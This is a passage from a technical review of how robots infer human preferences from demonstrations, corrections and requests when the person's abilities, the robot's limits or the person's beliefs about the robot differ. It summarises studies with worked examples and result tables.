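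Their proofs cover a person who always picks the best available option. If the robot assumes too large a set of available motions, the set may contain one that scores better under the person's true reward than anything they could do. The robot then gives the true reward probability zero, and in the worst case becomes certain of a wrong one. If the set is too small, in the worst case it contains only the demonstration, and the robot learns nothing, as with an arm that has only one speed. On the slow arm, a robot with only B in its set could not count the demonstration as evidence against the person caring only about speed, although someone who did would probably have shown A.

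Waiting for the person to reveal their whole choice set takes too long, because people seldom demonstrate what they don't want. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations.

Some researchers build the choice set from the demonstrations, adding variations that the person could probably have produced. Some variations are noisy versions of the same path, while others use fewer joystick commands or commands that change less over time. The original demonstration usually keeps the cup more upright than these variations do, so the robot infers that the person values an upright cup.

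Ten students tested the method by controlling a seven-jointed Franka arm with a two-axis joystick. They had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm's motion was noisy, and carry coffee although moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. Each gave three to five demonstrations per task. The method estimated their reward weights more accurately than both a standard method that assumed they could demonstrate any motion and one that used only noisy variations. Participants also rated it higher. The method needs tuning for each environment, and ten students from one university are a narrow group.

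The studies disagree about confidence as well as about advice. Freedman and colleagues found that a robot with too large a set of options tended to be less sure than it should have been, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it will be at least as sure as it should be. Their proof assumes that the person never makes mistakes, so an extra option can only rule rewards out. If the person's choices are noisy, an extra option can push belief either way. Suppose the robot is comparing reward 1 with a third reward, −0.25T, for someone who dislikes waiting and doesn't care about clearance. With the true set, one demonstration of B raises belief in reward 1 from 50% to 73%. With C wrongly included, belief rises to only 61%, because C beats B under both rewards.

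### From the person's abilities to the robot's

The sum in the noisy-choice formula is the same whether option C is missing because the person's hands were too unsteady or because the arm's joints were too slow, so the arithmetic in both studies also applies to the robot's limits. When someone guides an arm by hand, their choice set contains only the motions that they and the arm can manage together.

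The practical advice applies less well to robots. A designer has to guess what a person can do, so it makes sense to ask whether to guess too high or too low. But a robot's joint speeds and torques are on its data sheet or can be measured, so a designer can check whether the arm could have performed C before including it in the sum. The remaining guesswork concerns safety margins and cautious ratings.

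When the limit is uncertain, setting it too tight has the advantage that a demonstration can expose the mistake. If the designer thinks the arm cannot exceed 0.2 metres per second and someone guides it at 0.3, the demonstration proves the figure wrong. If the figure is too high, no demonstration will contradict it. Collecting demonstrations from more people doesn't help. People may be clumsy in different ways, but everyone who uses the slow arm runs into the same speed limit, so each new demonstration supports the same wrong conclusion.

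The benefit of a correct choice set also depends on whether the limit is in the controls or in the arm. In Jonnavittula and Losey's study, the controls made the task difficult, and the arm could carry the cup upright once it moved by itself, so the robot could improve on the demonstration immediately. If the arm itself is too slow, a correct choice set won't make it faster at the task the person showed. It only keeps the robot from wrongly inferring that the person prefers slowness and acting on that in later choices.

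### Follow-up work

Losey's group has since applied the idea to robots that copy behaviour without inferring a reward. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume the person may have meant an action slightly different from the one they showed. For each recorded action, the robot considers every action within a chosen distance Δ, leaving out any it cannot perform, and learns to act consistently within those bounds. At Δ = 0 it copies the person exactly. As Δ grows, its behaviour becomes simpler but may match the demonstrations less closely. Sagheb and Losey recommend values from 0.2 to 0.5 on a normalised scale, with larger values for novices. With data from 20 people, including in an air hockey task, their method generally learned better behaviour than existing methods. But because it never infers a reward, it cannot determine whether someone chose a slow pace or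 had no alternative.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, measured how much ignoring a limit lowers the success rate when the goal is already known. In their simulations, a helper robot carries an object with a partner that cannot move some joints fully, turn them quickly or push in every direction. The helper plans the pair's motion while either ignoring the partner's limits, inferring them from eight earlier demonstrations, or knowing them exactly. The table shows how often the pair succeeded.

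| Task | Limits ignored | Limits inferred | Limits known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions, clear path | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with obstacles | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| Two fixed arms, clear path | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with obstacles | 0% | 85% | 89% |
| Two arms on wheels, clear path | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with obstacles | 26% | 63% | 70% |

Ignoring the limits did not lower the success rate when the path was clear and the object was a simple rod, but the rate nearly halved once obstacles forced the pair to move differently. The two fixed arms always failed when the helper ignored the limits, even on a clear path. The helper already knew the goal in these cases, so the failures were in planning. They show how leaving out a limit affects a robot's actions, while the slow-arm example shows how it affects the robot's beliefs about a person.

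## When person and robot differ in ability, or the person misjudges the robot

When someone guides a slow arm by hand, the arm's speed holds back the person and the robot alike. In other arrangements their abilities differ. A joystick may be clumsier than the arm it steers, a recording may come from a more agile robot than the one that has to learn from it, and a new user may have the wrong idea of what the arm can do. A designer then has to keep three sets of motions apart:

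- the motions the robot can make
- the motions the person can show through the interface, such as a joystick or a hand on the arm
- the motions the person believes the robot can make

In the example of the arm carrying something past a seated person, the three motions are A (quick and close), B (slow and wide) and C (quick and wide). A person using a joystick that moves the arm along one axis at a time may be unable to demonstrate C, even if the arm is fast enough for it. If they demonstrate C on a fast arm and a slow arm has to learn from the recording, the slow arm can't reproduce the motion. If they believe the slow arm is fast, they may ask for C, which it can't perform.

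### Which set belongs in the formula

The kind of evidence determines which set of options the noisy-choice formula should sum over. The person's beliefs also affect what they expect each option to achieve.

| Evidence | Choice set | Where the person's beliefs come in |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Motions they can produce through the interface | What they expect each control to do |
| Correction | Pushes they can give | How they expect the robot to move afterwards |
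| Comparison | The two motions on show | What they assume about anything they couldn't see |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | What they expect the robot to do next |
| Spoken request or stated reward | Requests they could make | What they think the robot can do in response |

The set of motions the robot can make affects what the person chooses to show it only if it also limits what the person can show. But it always matters for planning, because the robot can choose only among those motions, whatever it has learned.

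When a person makes a spoken request, the sum may have to include motions the robot can't do. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the slow arm can do C, and asks for B. They could have asked for C, so C belongs in the sum, and the robot's belief that they like slow motion should rise from 50% to 70%. Including C was a mistake when the person was demonstrating, because they couldn't have chosen it then. If the request is for C instead of B, a robot that sums only over the motions it can do gives the request probability zero under every reward and learns nothing. With C in the sum, the request has probability 0.67 under reward 1 (dislikes waiting, values clearance) and 0.21 under reward 2 (likes slow motion), so belief in reward 1 rises from 50% to 76%.

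When a robot asks a person to compare two motions, it knows which motions it showed but may not know what the person believes they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents these beliefs with a function that assigns each observation a probability distribution over trajectories. The person's score for an observation is the average score of those trajectories, weighted by probability. For example, if a video shows how long the arm took but hides how close it came to the person at the table, a quick pass could be A or C. Someone with reward 1 who thinks both are equally likely will score it 1, halfway between 0 and 2, even if the arm nearly hit the person.

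### When the robot can do more than the person can show

A designer who knows exactly what a joystick allows can put that set in the sum. Otherwise they have to guess it, and the worst-case results of Jonnavittula and Losey favour guessing low. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, avoid the guess by learning a reward that ignores the person's actions. They assume a competent demonstrator whose available actions are some subset of the robot's, and the subset can be unknown. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, scores a state only by how close it is to the goal, and works as follows:

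1. A neural network learns to score the states in the demonstrations. A state with n steps left before the goal gets δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal scores 1, a state ten steps away 0.60 and a state twenty steps away 0.36.
2. The robot tries the task with its full range of actions. Its reward for each step is the score of the new state minus the score of the old one, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its behaviour.
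3. The robot checks which of the states it has visited the network can score reliably. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. A state counts as reliable if its answers vary less than those for the least certain demonstrated state.
4. If one attempt passes through two reliable states, the states between them get scores in between. If the two are twenty steps and ten steps from the goal, the state halfway along gets the score for fifteen steps, which is 0.46. Other new states get a target of zero.
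5. The network trains on the old and new scores together, and the cycle repeats. Early on, the robot replaces the in-between scores with zeros, and it phases them in gradually. When the researchers removed this precaution in a simulated picking task, the robot trusted its early guesses too much and failed.

The fourth step makes shortcuts worthwhile. An earlier method that also rewarded closeness to the goal pushed the score of every state from the robot's own attempts towards zero, so the robot gained little by leaving the demonstrated path.

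The researchers compared LfCD-GRIP with that earlier method and with four others. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL rewards the robot for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's, and GAIfO does the same without using actions. SSRR, a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, adds noise to them and learns to rank the results. The table gives average durations, with failed attempts in simulation counted at the maximum length.

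| Task | Restriction on the demonstrator | Demonstrator | Best rival | LfCD-GRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, simulated | No diagonal moves | 32 steps | Over 32 steps | 25 steps |
| Maze, simulated | A tenth of the full acceleration | 264 steps | 113 steps | 100 to 103 steps |
| Lifting a cube, real WidowX arm | One axis at a time | Not reported | 100 s | 12 s |

The shortest path through the grid takes 24 steps. For the WidowX arm, the researchers collected 550 demonstrations in simulation with a game controller, trained there, and transferred the result to the real arm. Only behavioural cloning and LfCD-GRIP learned the task, and LfCD-GRIP was about eight times as fast. The set-up was simple: the gripper always pointed down and the cube was in one of three fixed places. LfCD-GRIP also did best in two simulated tasks that involved picking up or pushing an object with an arm. When the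 demonstrator and the robot had the same restrictions, it was only competitive with the other methods.

In the maze, LfCD-GRIP reached the goal every time, compared with 69% of the time for GAIL, 51% for GAIfO and 12% for behavioural cloning. GAIfO's actions were all outside the demonstrator's range, so using the robot's extra ability was not enough without a reward that could guide the robot through unfamiliar states. Adding a time penalty to the earlier closeness method didn't help either. The three penalty sizes gave averages of 111 to 119 steps, compared with 112 without a penalty. If failure ends the attempt, a time penalty can even teach the robot to fail quickly.

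However, LfCD-GRIP treats everything about the demonstration except its goal as a side effect of the joystick. If a person moves a cup slowly round a laptop, the learned reward doesn't reflect a preference for moving slowly or avoiding the laptop. A path over the keyboard would score well if it linked two reliable states. The method also rewards speed, which the person may not want. The rewards along any path add up to the final score minus the starting score, so a slow trip and a quick one earn the same total until the learning algorithm discounts later rewards. Li and colleagues restrict the method to tasks with a clear goal state, but a person may still care how the robot reaches that goal.

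### When the robot can do less than the demonstrator

Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, imagine the opposite case. A laboratory has recorded a seven-joint robot arm putting a book on a crowded shelf, and later buys a three-joint one. In some recordings the arm lifts the book over those already there, which the new arm can also do. In others it moves the book around them. The new arm can't do this, and may hit the books if it follows the recording as closely as it can.

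The designer could sort the recordings into possible and impossible ones. This would need an accurate model of which action produces which movement, and it would discard recordings the arm could almost follow. Cao and colleagues compute a graded score instead. In simulation or on the real robot, the new arm starts where a recording starts and practises staying close to it, with a reward at each step equal to minus its distance from the recorded state. How well it can do determines the score of recording ξ:

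w(ξ) = exp((−Σ γᵗ · dₜ − C) / σ)

Here dₜ is the distance at step t. The discount γ is below 1 so that later distances count less. An arm that falls behind early tends to drift further away, and without the discount those later distances would make all the impossible recordings look equally bad. C is usually the lowest discounted total distance for any recording, so the easiest recording to follow scores 1, and σ sets how quickly the score falls as the total rises. If C is 0 and σ is 0.1, a total of 0.1 scores 0.37 and a total of 0.5 scores 0.007.

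The arm then learns by imitating movements drawn at random from the recordings, with high-scoring recordings drawn more often. It imitates the recorded states and ignores the actions, because an arm with three joints cannot use commands for seven. The scores also show which demonstrators are most like the learner, which can guide further data collection.

These are early results. On a real Franka arm restricted to one plane, the researchers used 43 recordings from the unrestricted arm and 5 from the restricted one. Over 100 trials, their method succeeded more often than plain GAIL, an earlier feasibility score, and a method that follows recorded states more strictly, by a statistically significant margin. In simulation, four walking, hopping or swimming robots learned from demonstrators with different joint limits, foot friction, motor strength or gravity. Their method had the highest average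 return for all four, but for two of them its lead over the earlier feasibility score could have been chance (p = 0.12 and p = 0.19). The stricter method did worse than plain GAIL because most of the recordings came from robots unlike the learner.

The score measures how well the new robot can follow a recording, not how much the recording reveals about the person. A slow arm using this method would largely ignore a recording of C, although C is the most informative of the three motions. If the robot instead infers a reward and sums over the demonstrator's options, one recording of C raises its belief in reward 1 to 76%. It can then do B, the closest motion it can manage, and make a quick wide pass on a shorter trip when it can. Weighting recordings by feasibility makes sense for a robot that copies, but a robot that infers preferences should also use recordings of motions it can't perform.

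Cao and colleagues note that their method does not handle demonstrators who are more restricted than the learner. Every recording made with a clumsy joystick would score well on a capable arm, so the arm would learn to copy the clumsy movements.

### When the person misunderstands the controls

People can also choose the wrong action because they misjudge what it will do. Someone who ignores the momentum of a cart will brake too late and run past the desk. If the robot assumes they understood the cart, it will conclude they wanted to go past the desk.

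Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act nearly as well as possible given their own beliefs about the dynamics. They keep the action-by-action version of the noisy-choice formula, in which Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from action a in state s, but they calculate Q from what the person believes:

Q(s, a) = average, over the next states s′ that the person expects, of [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

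V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, again according to the person's beliefs. The person chooses which button to press based on those beliefs, but the real dynamics still determine where the machine goes.

The method starts with observations of people doing tasks with known goals. It searches for the beliefs about the dynamics that make these people's actions most probable, while keeping the Q-function consistent with those beliefs. It then holds the beliefs fixed and uses them to interpret people's actions when the goal is unknown.

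Even when the person's goals are known, different beliefs about what the controls do can explain the same actions. If the robot watches someone steer towards a single target, the belief that every button leads straight to that target explains everything they press. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, since no such belief can fit them all. They also test the assumption that the person may confuse which action has which effect, but expects only effects that some real action could produce.

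In one simulation, a user moved around a 7 × 7 grid using buttons that did not do what the user thought. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user understands the buttons, failed to recover the user's reward. It recovered the reward accurately when it used the user's beliefs about the buttons, which had been learned first. Learning the beliefs and reward together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

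The researchers then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine landing sites, and each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The program represented the players' beliefs about the game's physics as a mixture of 100 random settings, and the best explanation of their play was that they acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help, the program worked out where the player expected a button to take the craft and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there.

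With help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their ratings suggest they could tell the difference between what they pressed and what they meant to do. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 with help, while their agreement that it carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance.

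These are early results from a small group, and they may not mean that people thought the game was slower than it is. Someone who knows how fast the game runs but can't react in time may press the same buttons as someone who thinks it is slower. Reddy and colleagues also allow that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. Slowing the craft helps in either case, but the distinction matters for inferring rewards. Explaining the controls may correct a false belief, whereas slow reactions limit what a person can show however well they understand the game.

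### When a request rests on a wrong idea of the robot

People who give a robot a goal instead of pressing buttons still have expectations about how it will act. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a person who asks a household robot for tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor, and the person wants the good ones higher up. The person suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that it can't climb ladders.

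The robot can't carry out the plan, but it can use the plan to infer what the person wants. It simulates the plan in the person's model, where robots can climb ladders, and gets the final state the person expects, in which there is tea made with good leaves and the robot has used the ladder. The true goal must include the tea, which the person asked for, and can't include anything outside that final state. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves it but not the true goal. Making tea with the poor leaves is such a plan.

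The robot does not have to find out exactly what the true goal is. If it can achieve everything in the expected final state by some other route, it does so without asking. If it can't, it asks about one fact at a time, starting with the most useful. To estimate how likely a fact f is to be part of the goal, it uses a version of the noisy-choice formula:

P(f is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β · |cost of the person's plan − cost of the cheapest plan that also achieves f|)

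It calculates both costs in the person's model. Fetching a ladder makes sense if the person wants tea with good leaves but not if any tea will do, so the good leaves get a high probability. Using the ladder also gets a high probability, so the robot has to ask whether the person cares about that. The robot stops asking when the person insists on something impossible, or when it finds a plan that satisfies everything they have confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about.

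In the tea example, the robot needed 4.2 questions on average, out of a possible 8. The researchers also took 25 standard planning problems, deleted one condition from each goal, and created the person's model by removing some of the conditions and side effects of the robot's actions. The robot asked no questions in 13 of the 25. It saved few questions when the final state contained few facts. One block-stacking problem, for example, took 7.3 questions out of 8. A program answered the questions, so these early results don't show whether people would answer them well.

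### Stated rewards as evidence of expectations

In *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), the same researchers extend the idea to reward functions. They argue that people write a reward function to get certain behaviour, and that they choose it by imagining what the robot would do with it. The framework uses policies, which are rules that assign an action to every state, and a frequency x(s) that measures how often a policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. It has four definitions:

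- An expectation is a condition on how often the robot visits a group of states. For example, "never spill" sets the total frequency of the spilled states to 0.
- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose for it would meet all their expectations in their own model.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot's model breaks an expectation there.
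- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the robot's model.

Suppose someone thinks an arm can do only A and B, and expects it to pass slowly and widely. They write reward 1, −0.25T + 5d, which works in their model because B scores 1 and A scores 0. But the arm can also do C, which scores 2, so it does C and passes quickly. Reward 1 is therefore human-sufficient but misspecified. Reward 2, 0.25T, would have produced B whether or not the arm could do C, but the person had no reason to prefer it.

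Sometimes no such reward exists. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove this with a robot that can press one of two switches and then can't act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person wants the safe state but has the switches the wrong way round. Any reward that makes the robot press the right switch looks wrong to the person, because in their model that switch leads to the unsafe state. A method that searches for the person's one true reward, to use in both the person's model and the robot's, therefore can't succeed here.

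This example depends on attaching the reward to pressing a switch. If the person could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would lead to the correct switch in both models. This gives designers a reason to prefer rewards that score outcomes over rewards that score actions. Outcome rewards can still go wrong because people leave out things they believe can't happen. In one of the paper's examples, a person doesn't forbid the robot to jump on the table because they think it can't.

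Since the reward may not carry over, the robot has to recover the expectations behind it. The algorithm covers people who want the robot to reach some states and stay out of others. It assumes that they expect the robot to behave optimally, and it proceeds in three stages:

1. In the person's model, it lists every state that no optimal policy visits. All the forbidden states must be on this list, because otherwise the person would have expected the reward to lead to one of them.
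2. It also lists every state that all optimal policies visit. This list must contain everything the person wants the robot to reach.
3. In the robot's model, it looks for a policy that avoids the first list and visits the second. If there is none, it asks about a state that causes a conflict ("do I need to avoid this?"), updates the lists and tries again.

Each stage uses linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers solve efficiently. For example, to test whether a state belongs on the first list, the program looks for the optimal policy that visits the state most often. If even that policy never visits the state, the state goes on the list.

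The researchers tested the method on five kinds of grid world, in which the person's model was wrong about such things as obstacles, doors or a moving walkway. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and the method took under five minutes in the largest grids. The hardest case had 121 states, so the robot asked about roughly one in eight. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to a true one, took less than a second, but its behaviour broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Another method that asks questions failed to solve any problem within 30 minutes. The new method broke no expectations, which its design guarantees if the robot has the right model of the person's beliefs.

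### Are people's beliefs about robots too hard to learn?

The main objection to this approach concerns that proviso. Both of Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithms take the person's model as an input, which a real robot would have to obtain. Reddy and colleagues report that learning beliefs from behaviour is usually too difficult when the person's rewards are also unknown. Even with known rewards, their models of belief had at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks, far fewer than a person's ideas about a household robot would need. Their method also assumes fixed beliefs, but people change their minds about a robot as they watch it work.

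People also start with assumptions about what a robot knows. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studied people observing robots that learn by trial and error. The observers assumed the robot understood its environment in detail, and they seemed to interpret it much as they would another person. According to the study, people may teach a robot in counterproductive ways when their assumptions differ from what it really knows.

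Mechergui and Sreedharan reply that others, including Reddy and colleagues, have already shown how to learn such models, and that their own framework could start from those. This is only partly convincing, because the learned models describe how controls respond, while the tea example requires knowing that someone thinks a robot can climb a ladder. The 2023 paper leaves the problem to future work.

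*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the robot knows the person's model. Instead, the robot works with a set of models the person might have. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. They expect to cross the river and walk through the centre, and may have been looking forward to it, but they don't mention it because they think every route goes that way. The robot looks for states, such as being in the centre, that every successful route must pass through in at least one of the possible models. If it can't visit them all, it asks the person which ones matter.

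There may be infinitely many possible models, but the states that every route must pass through depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. If there are finitely many states, the robot therefore has only finitely many cases to check. In three of four simulated 8 × 8 grid environments, it asked 3.2 questions on average, while a robot that asked about every state that all routes must pass through asked 11.6. In the fourth, both asked 3.2. The researchers haven't yet tested the method with people. It also gets slower as the grids grow, and some of the preparation takes about five minutes for an 8 × 8 grid.

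Another approach is to infer less about the person. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that the assistant knows how the environment works and has to infer only the user's memory limits. The assistant can then track the false beliefs that forgetting causes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards from examples of behaviour whose rewards are known, without an explicit model of the person. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. But the method relies on later users behaving like the people in the examples. If a new arm changes what users expect, the designer may need to collect new examples.

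The robot could also try to correct the person's beliefs. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks household objects are, compares this with what it has seen, and uses a language model to pick out the mistakes that matter for the person's current activity, so that it can point them out. That work concerns the location of objects, not the robot's abilities. In the tea example, a robot using the same approach would mention that it can't climb ladders, and the person could then make a new request based on what the robot can do.

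## What the robot should do when the person's wish is out of reach

A robot that knows what a person wants but can't provide it still has to decide what to do. Suppose someone shows a robot arm where the plates go by putting one at the back of the top kitchen shelf, but the arm can reach only the edge of that shelf. The table lists where the plate could end up, with invented rewards for a person who wants a clear counter.

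| Place | Distance from the person's spot | Can the arm put it there? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the top shelf | 0 cm | No | 10 |
| Edge of the top shelf | 20 cm | Yes | −20 |
| Lower shelf | 40 cm | Yes | 8 |
| Counter | 90 cm | Yes | 3 |

If the arm copies the person as closely as it can, it leaves the plate on the edge of the top shelf, where the plate will probably fall. If it maximises the inferred reward within its limits, it puts the plate on the lower shelf.

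### Why matching behaviour and maximising reward come apart

Copying works well for a robot that can do whatever the person did. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual guarantee for learners that match the features of a demonstration. If the demonstrations' features are within ε of the best possible ones, and the learner's are within ε of the demonstrations', the learner's reward is at most 2ε below the best. This holds for any reward weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know the weights.

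The guarantee is of little use when the learner can't get close to the demonstration. Distance measures how far the learner departs from it but not in which direction, and the reward depends on the direction. On the shelf, a departure of 20 cm towards the edge breaks a plate, while one of 40 cm downwards loses two points.

In an example from Tschiatschek and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid collecting stars worth 1 and pluses worth 0.9, which reappear as soon as it picks them up. The best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But the learner must keep the probability that it is within one cell of a green square to at most 0.1, and there are green squares near the stars.

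To simplify the numbers, suppose the learner can spend at most 10% of its time at stars, while the teacher spends 100% of its time at stars and none at pluses. The learner matches the teacher most closely by spending 10% of its time at stars and none at pluses, because any time at pluses takes it further from the demonstration. This earns it a reward of 0.1. If it spent the other 90% of its time at pluses, it would earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

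### Teaching a learner that has its own constraints

Tschiatschek and colleagues call the learner's constraints its preferences, and allow them to represent habits, a different view of the world or physical limits. The learner keeps two sets of features. The reward features μ_r record what it collects, and the constraint features μ_c record how often it does something it should avoid. Both are totals over time, with later steps counting for less. A learner with hard constraints chooses the policy π that solves

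minimise ‖μ_r(π) − μ_r(teacher)‖, subject to g(μ_c(π)) ≤ 0 for every constraint g

If the learner can match the teacher within its constraints, it does so exactly. Otherwise it picks the closest match it can manage. A learner with soft constraints may break them at a price:

maximise H(π) − C_r × (mismatch with the teacher) − C_c × (violation of the constraints)

Here H(π) measures how random the learner's actions are. Including it favours the policy that adds the fewest assumptions to what the demonstrations show. C_r and C_c set how much weight the learner gives to matching the teacher and to keeping to its constraints, respectively.

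A learner-agnostic teacher ignores the constraints and demonstrates the best policy. A learner-aware teacher chooses demonstrations that lead this particular learner to a good policy. If the constraints are hard and the teacher knows them, it finds the best policy that the learner can match and demonstrates that. When the constraints are linear, a linear program solves this exactly. The learner's gain is

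reward of the best policy it can match − reward of its closest match to the overall best policy

The gain is never negative, because the closest match is one of the policies the teacher could have chosen. In the simplified star example, the gain is 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81.

With soft constraints, the teacher has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, because it searches for the demonstrations that lead the learner's optimisation to the highest reward. The researchers replace the learner's problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. The search can still get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, so they run it from two starting points and keep the better result.

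They tested this in ten random 10 × 10 grids with stars, pluses and dots worth 0.2. Green squares were near stars and yellow squares near pluses. The table gives the average reward of learners with soft constraints, for C_r = 5 and C_c = 10.

| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores this | Teacher accounts for this |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Being within one cell of green | 0.01 | 7.20 |
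| Being within two cells of green, or on yellow | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Being within two cells of green or one of yellow | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Being within two cells of green or yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The learner-agnostic teacher mostly demonstrates collecting the most valuable objects. If the learner has to avoid those, it never learns that the others are worth collecting. The two teachers did equally well when C_r was 10 and C_c was 1, because the learner then mostly ignored its constraints.

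### When the teacher doesn't know the constraints

Without feedback from the learner, a teacher who doesn't know its constraints can generally do no better than ignore them. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore let teacher and learner interact in rounds. The teacher demonstrates, the learner responds with its closest match, and the teacher adjusts the next demonstration.

In the AdAware-Vol method, the teacher gradually learns what the learner can do. At first, the teacher assumes that the learner can match any policy. When the learner falls short, the teacher draws a plane through the learner's features, at right angles to the line between them and the demonstration, and rules out everything on the demonstration's side. The learner's feasible set is convex, so if it contained a point beyond the plane, the learner could have found a closer match. The teacher then demonstrates the best policy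 that remains. The process stops when the learner comes within ε of the demonstration, and its reward is then within ε of the best it can achieve. With m linear constraints and d reward features, the method takes at most on the order of mᵈ rounds.

AdAware-Lin instead starts from the learner's latest behavior and demonstrates something better, moving the features in the direction of the reward weights. It uses binary search to find the largest step that a real policy can achieve. If the teacher can always find a step of some minimum size, the learner improves every round and eventually comes within 2ε of its best possible performance.

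In simulations with hard constraints, both methods performed nearly as well as a teacher that knew the constraints. They did much better than a teacher that ignored the constraints and one that assumed the strictest possible learner. These are early results, and both the teacher and the learner were programs.

In all of this, the teacher adapts to the learner, which still copies as closely as it can. A person could adapt to the short arm in the same way by putting a plate on the lower shelf. But they would have to know how far the arm reaches, and the robot would have to leave the top shelf out of the choice set when it interpreted the demonstration. Tschiatschek and colleagues leave to future work the learner's side of the problem, which is how to learn efficiently from a fixed and possibly poor set of demonstrations.

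### Finding out the second choice

A robot that infers a reward and maximises it within its limits doesn't need the person to adapt, but it must know their second choice. Suppose another person keeps the lower shelf for glasses and would rather leave plates on the counter. For them, the lower shelf is worth 3 and the counter 8. The two people have the same four rewards with these two swapped, so the noisy-choice formula gives the back of the top shelf the same probability for both. Even after watching a hundred plates go there, the robot couldn't tell which of the two people it was watching.

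Demonstrations in a kitchen where the top shelf is full would help, because each person would then show their second choice. Earlier methods for teaching inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learners worked within a single environment, but Larian and colleagues choose the environments as well as the feedback. With the same budget, their method led to lower regret in new environments than spreading feedback uniformly did.

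A person may volunteer a second choice if they know the robot's arm is short, but they have no reason to if they expect it to reach the top shelf, as in the work on expectation alignment.

*COMMET* (2025) treats the choice of compromise as a preference to learn. When a container is full or an object is missing, its household robot has several ways to resolve the conflict. A language model, GPT-4o, uses five earlier cases to pick the option that best fits the user's preferences. For the plates, these would need to be cases where a shelf was unavailable.

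### Dividing the work

The person in the kitchen can reach the top shelf, so the robot could bring them the plates and leave the last step to them. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) studies how a robot can infer which parts of a shared task a person wants to do. In its example, a person and a robot unload a dishwasher. The person doesn't trust the robot with glass and china, and the robot handles plates most safely because they stand upright. A good division gives the plates and cutlery to the robot and the glassware and other china to the person.

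Zhao and colleagues add up three terms:

team reward = task reward + robot's term + person's term

The robot's term depends on the robot's actions, and the person's term on the person's actions. The person knows all three terms, while the robot has to infer the person's. The robot's term works as a penalty. For example, a two-fingered gripper struggles with smooth surfaces, so picking up a glass scores low. An unreachable shelf would have to be a constraint instead.

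The robot interprets the person's action by assuming that they expect it to respond in the best possible way. For each possible version of the person's term, it calculates the highest team reward that their action could have led to. If no other action could have led to a higher reward under a version, the robot increases that version's weight by a factor of about 2.2 relative to the rest. It then chooses its own action to maximize the expected team reward.

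An information-seeking version of the robot also tries to leave the person a choice that shows what they want. In one example, the team has to unload three bowls and a cup, and the robot's own term favours the cup. If the robot takes the cup first, only bowls are left, so the person's next pick reveals nothing about their wishes. If the robot starts with a bowl, the person takes the cup, and the team scores 25 instead of 22.

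The researchers simulated a tidying task in 100 random configurations. Each robot generally did best when the simulated person behaved as that robot assumed. Zhao and colleagues' robots also reached the optimum with a noise-free person whom none of the robots had modelled correctly. The information-seeking version was not significantly better than the basic one.

In a pilot study, five people tidied up with each of four robots by controlling one of two simulated arms. The table shows the average share of the best possible reward that the teams earned in the last of three rounds.

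| Robot | Share of the best reward |
|---|---|
| Separate terms, information-seeking | 86% |
| Separate terms, basic version | 72% |
| One reward learned for the whole team | 62% |
| Assumes the person is deliberately teaching it | 48% |

Participants also rated the two robots with separate terms as more fluent to work with. The gap between these robots and the one that learned a single reward is only weak evidence for keeping the person's wishes apart from the robot's constraints, because the single-reward robot also used a different learning method, which can't learn anything without successful demonstrations. The pilot is also an early result, with a sample too small for statistical tests.

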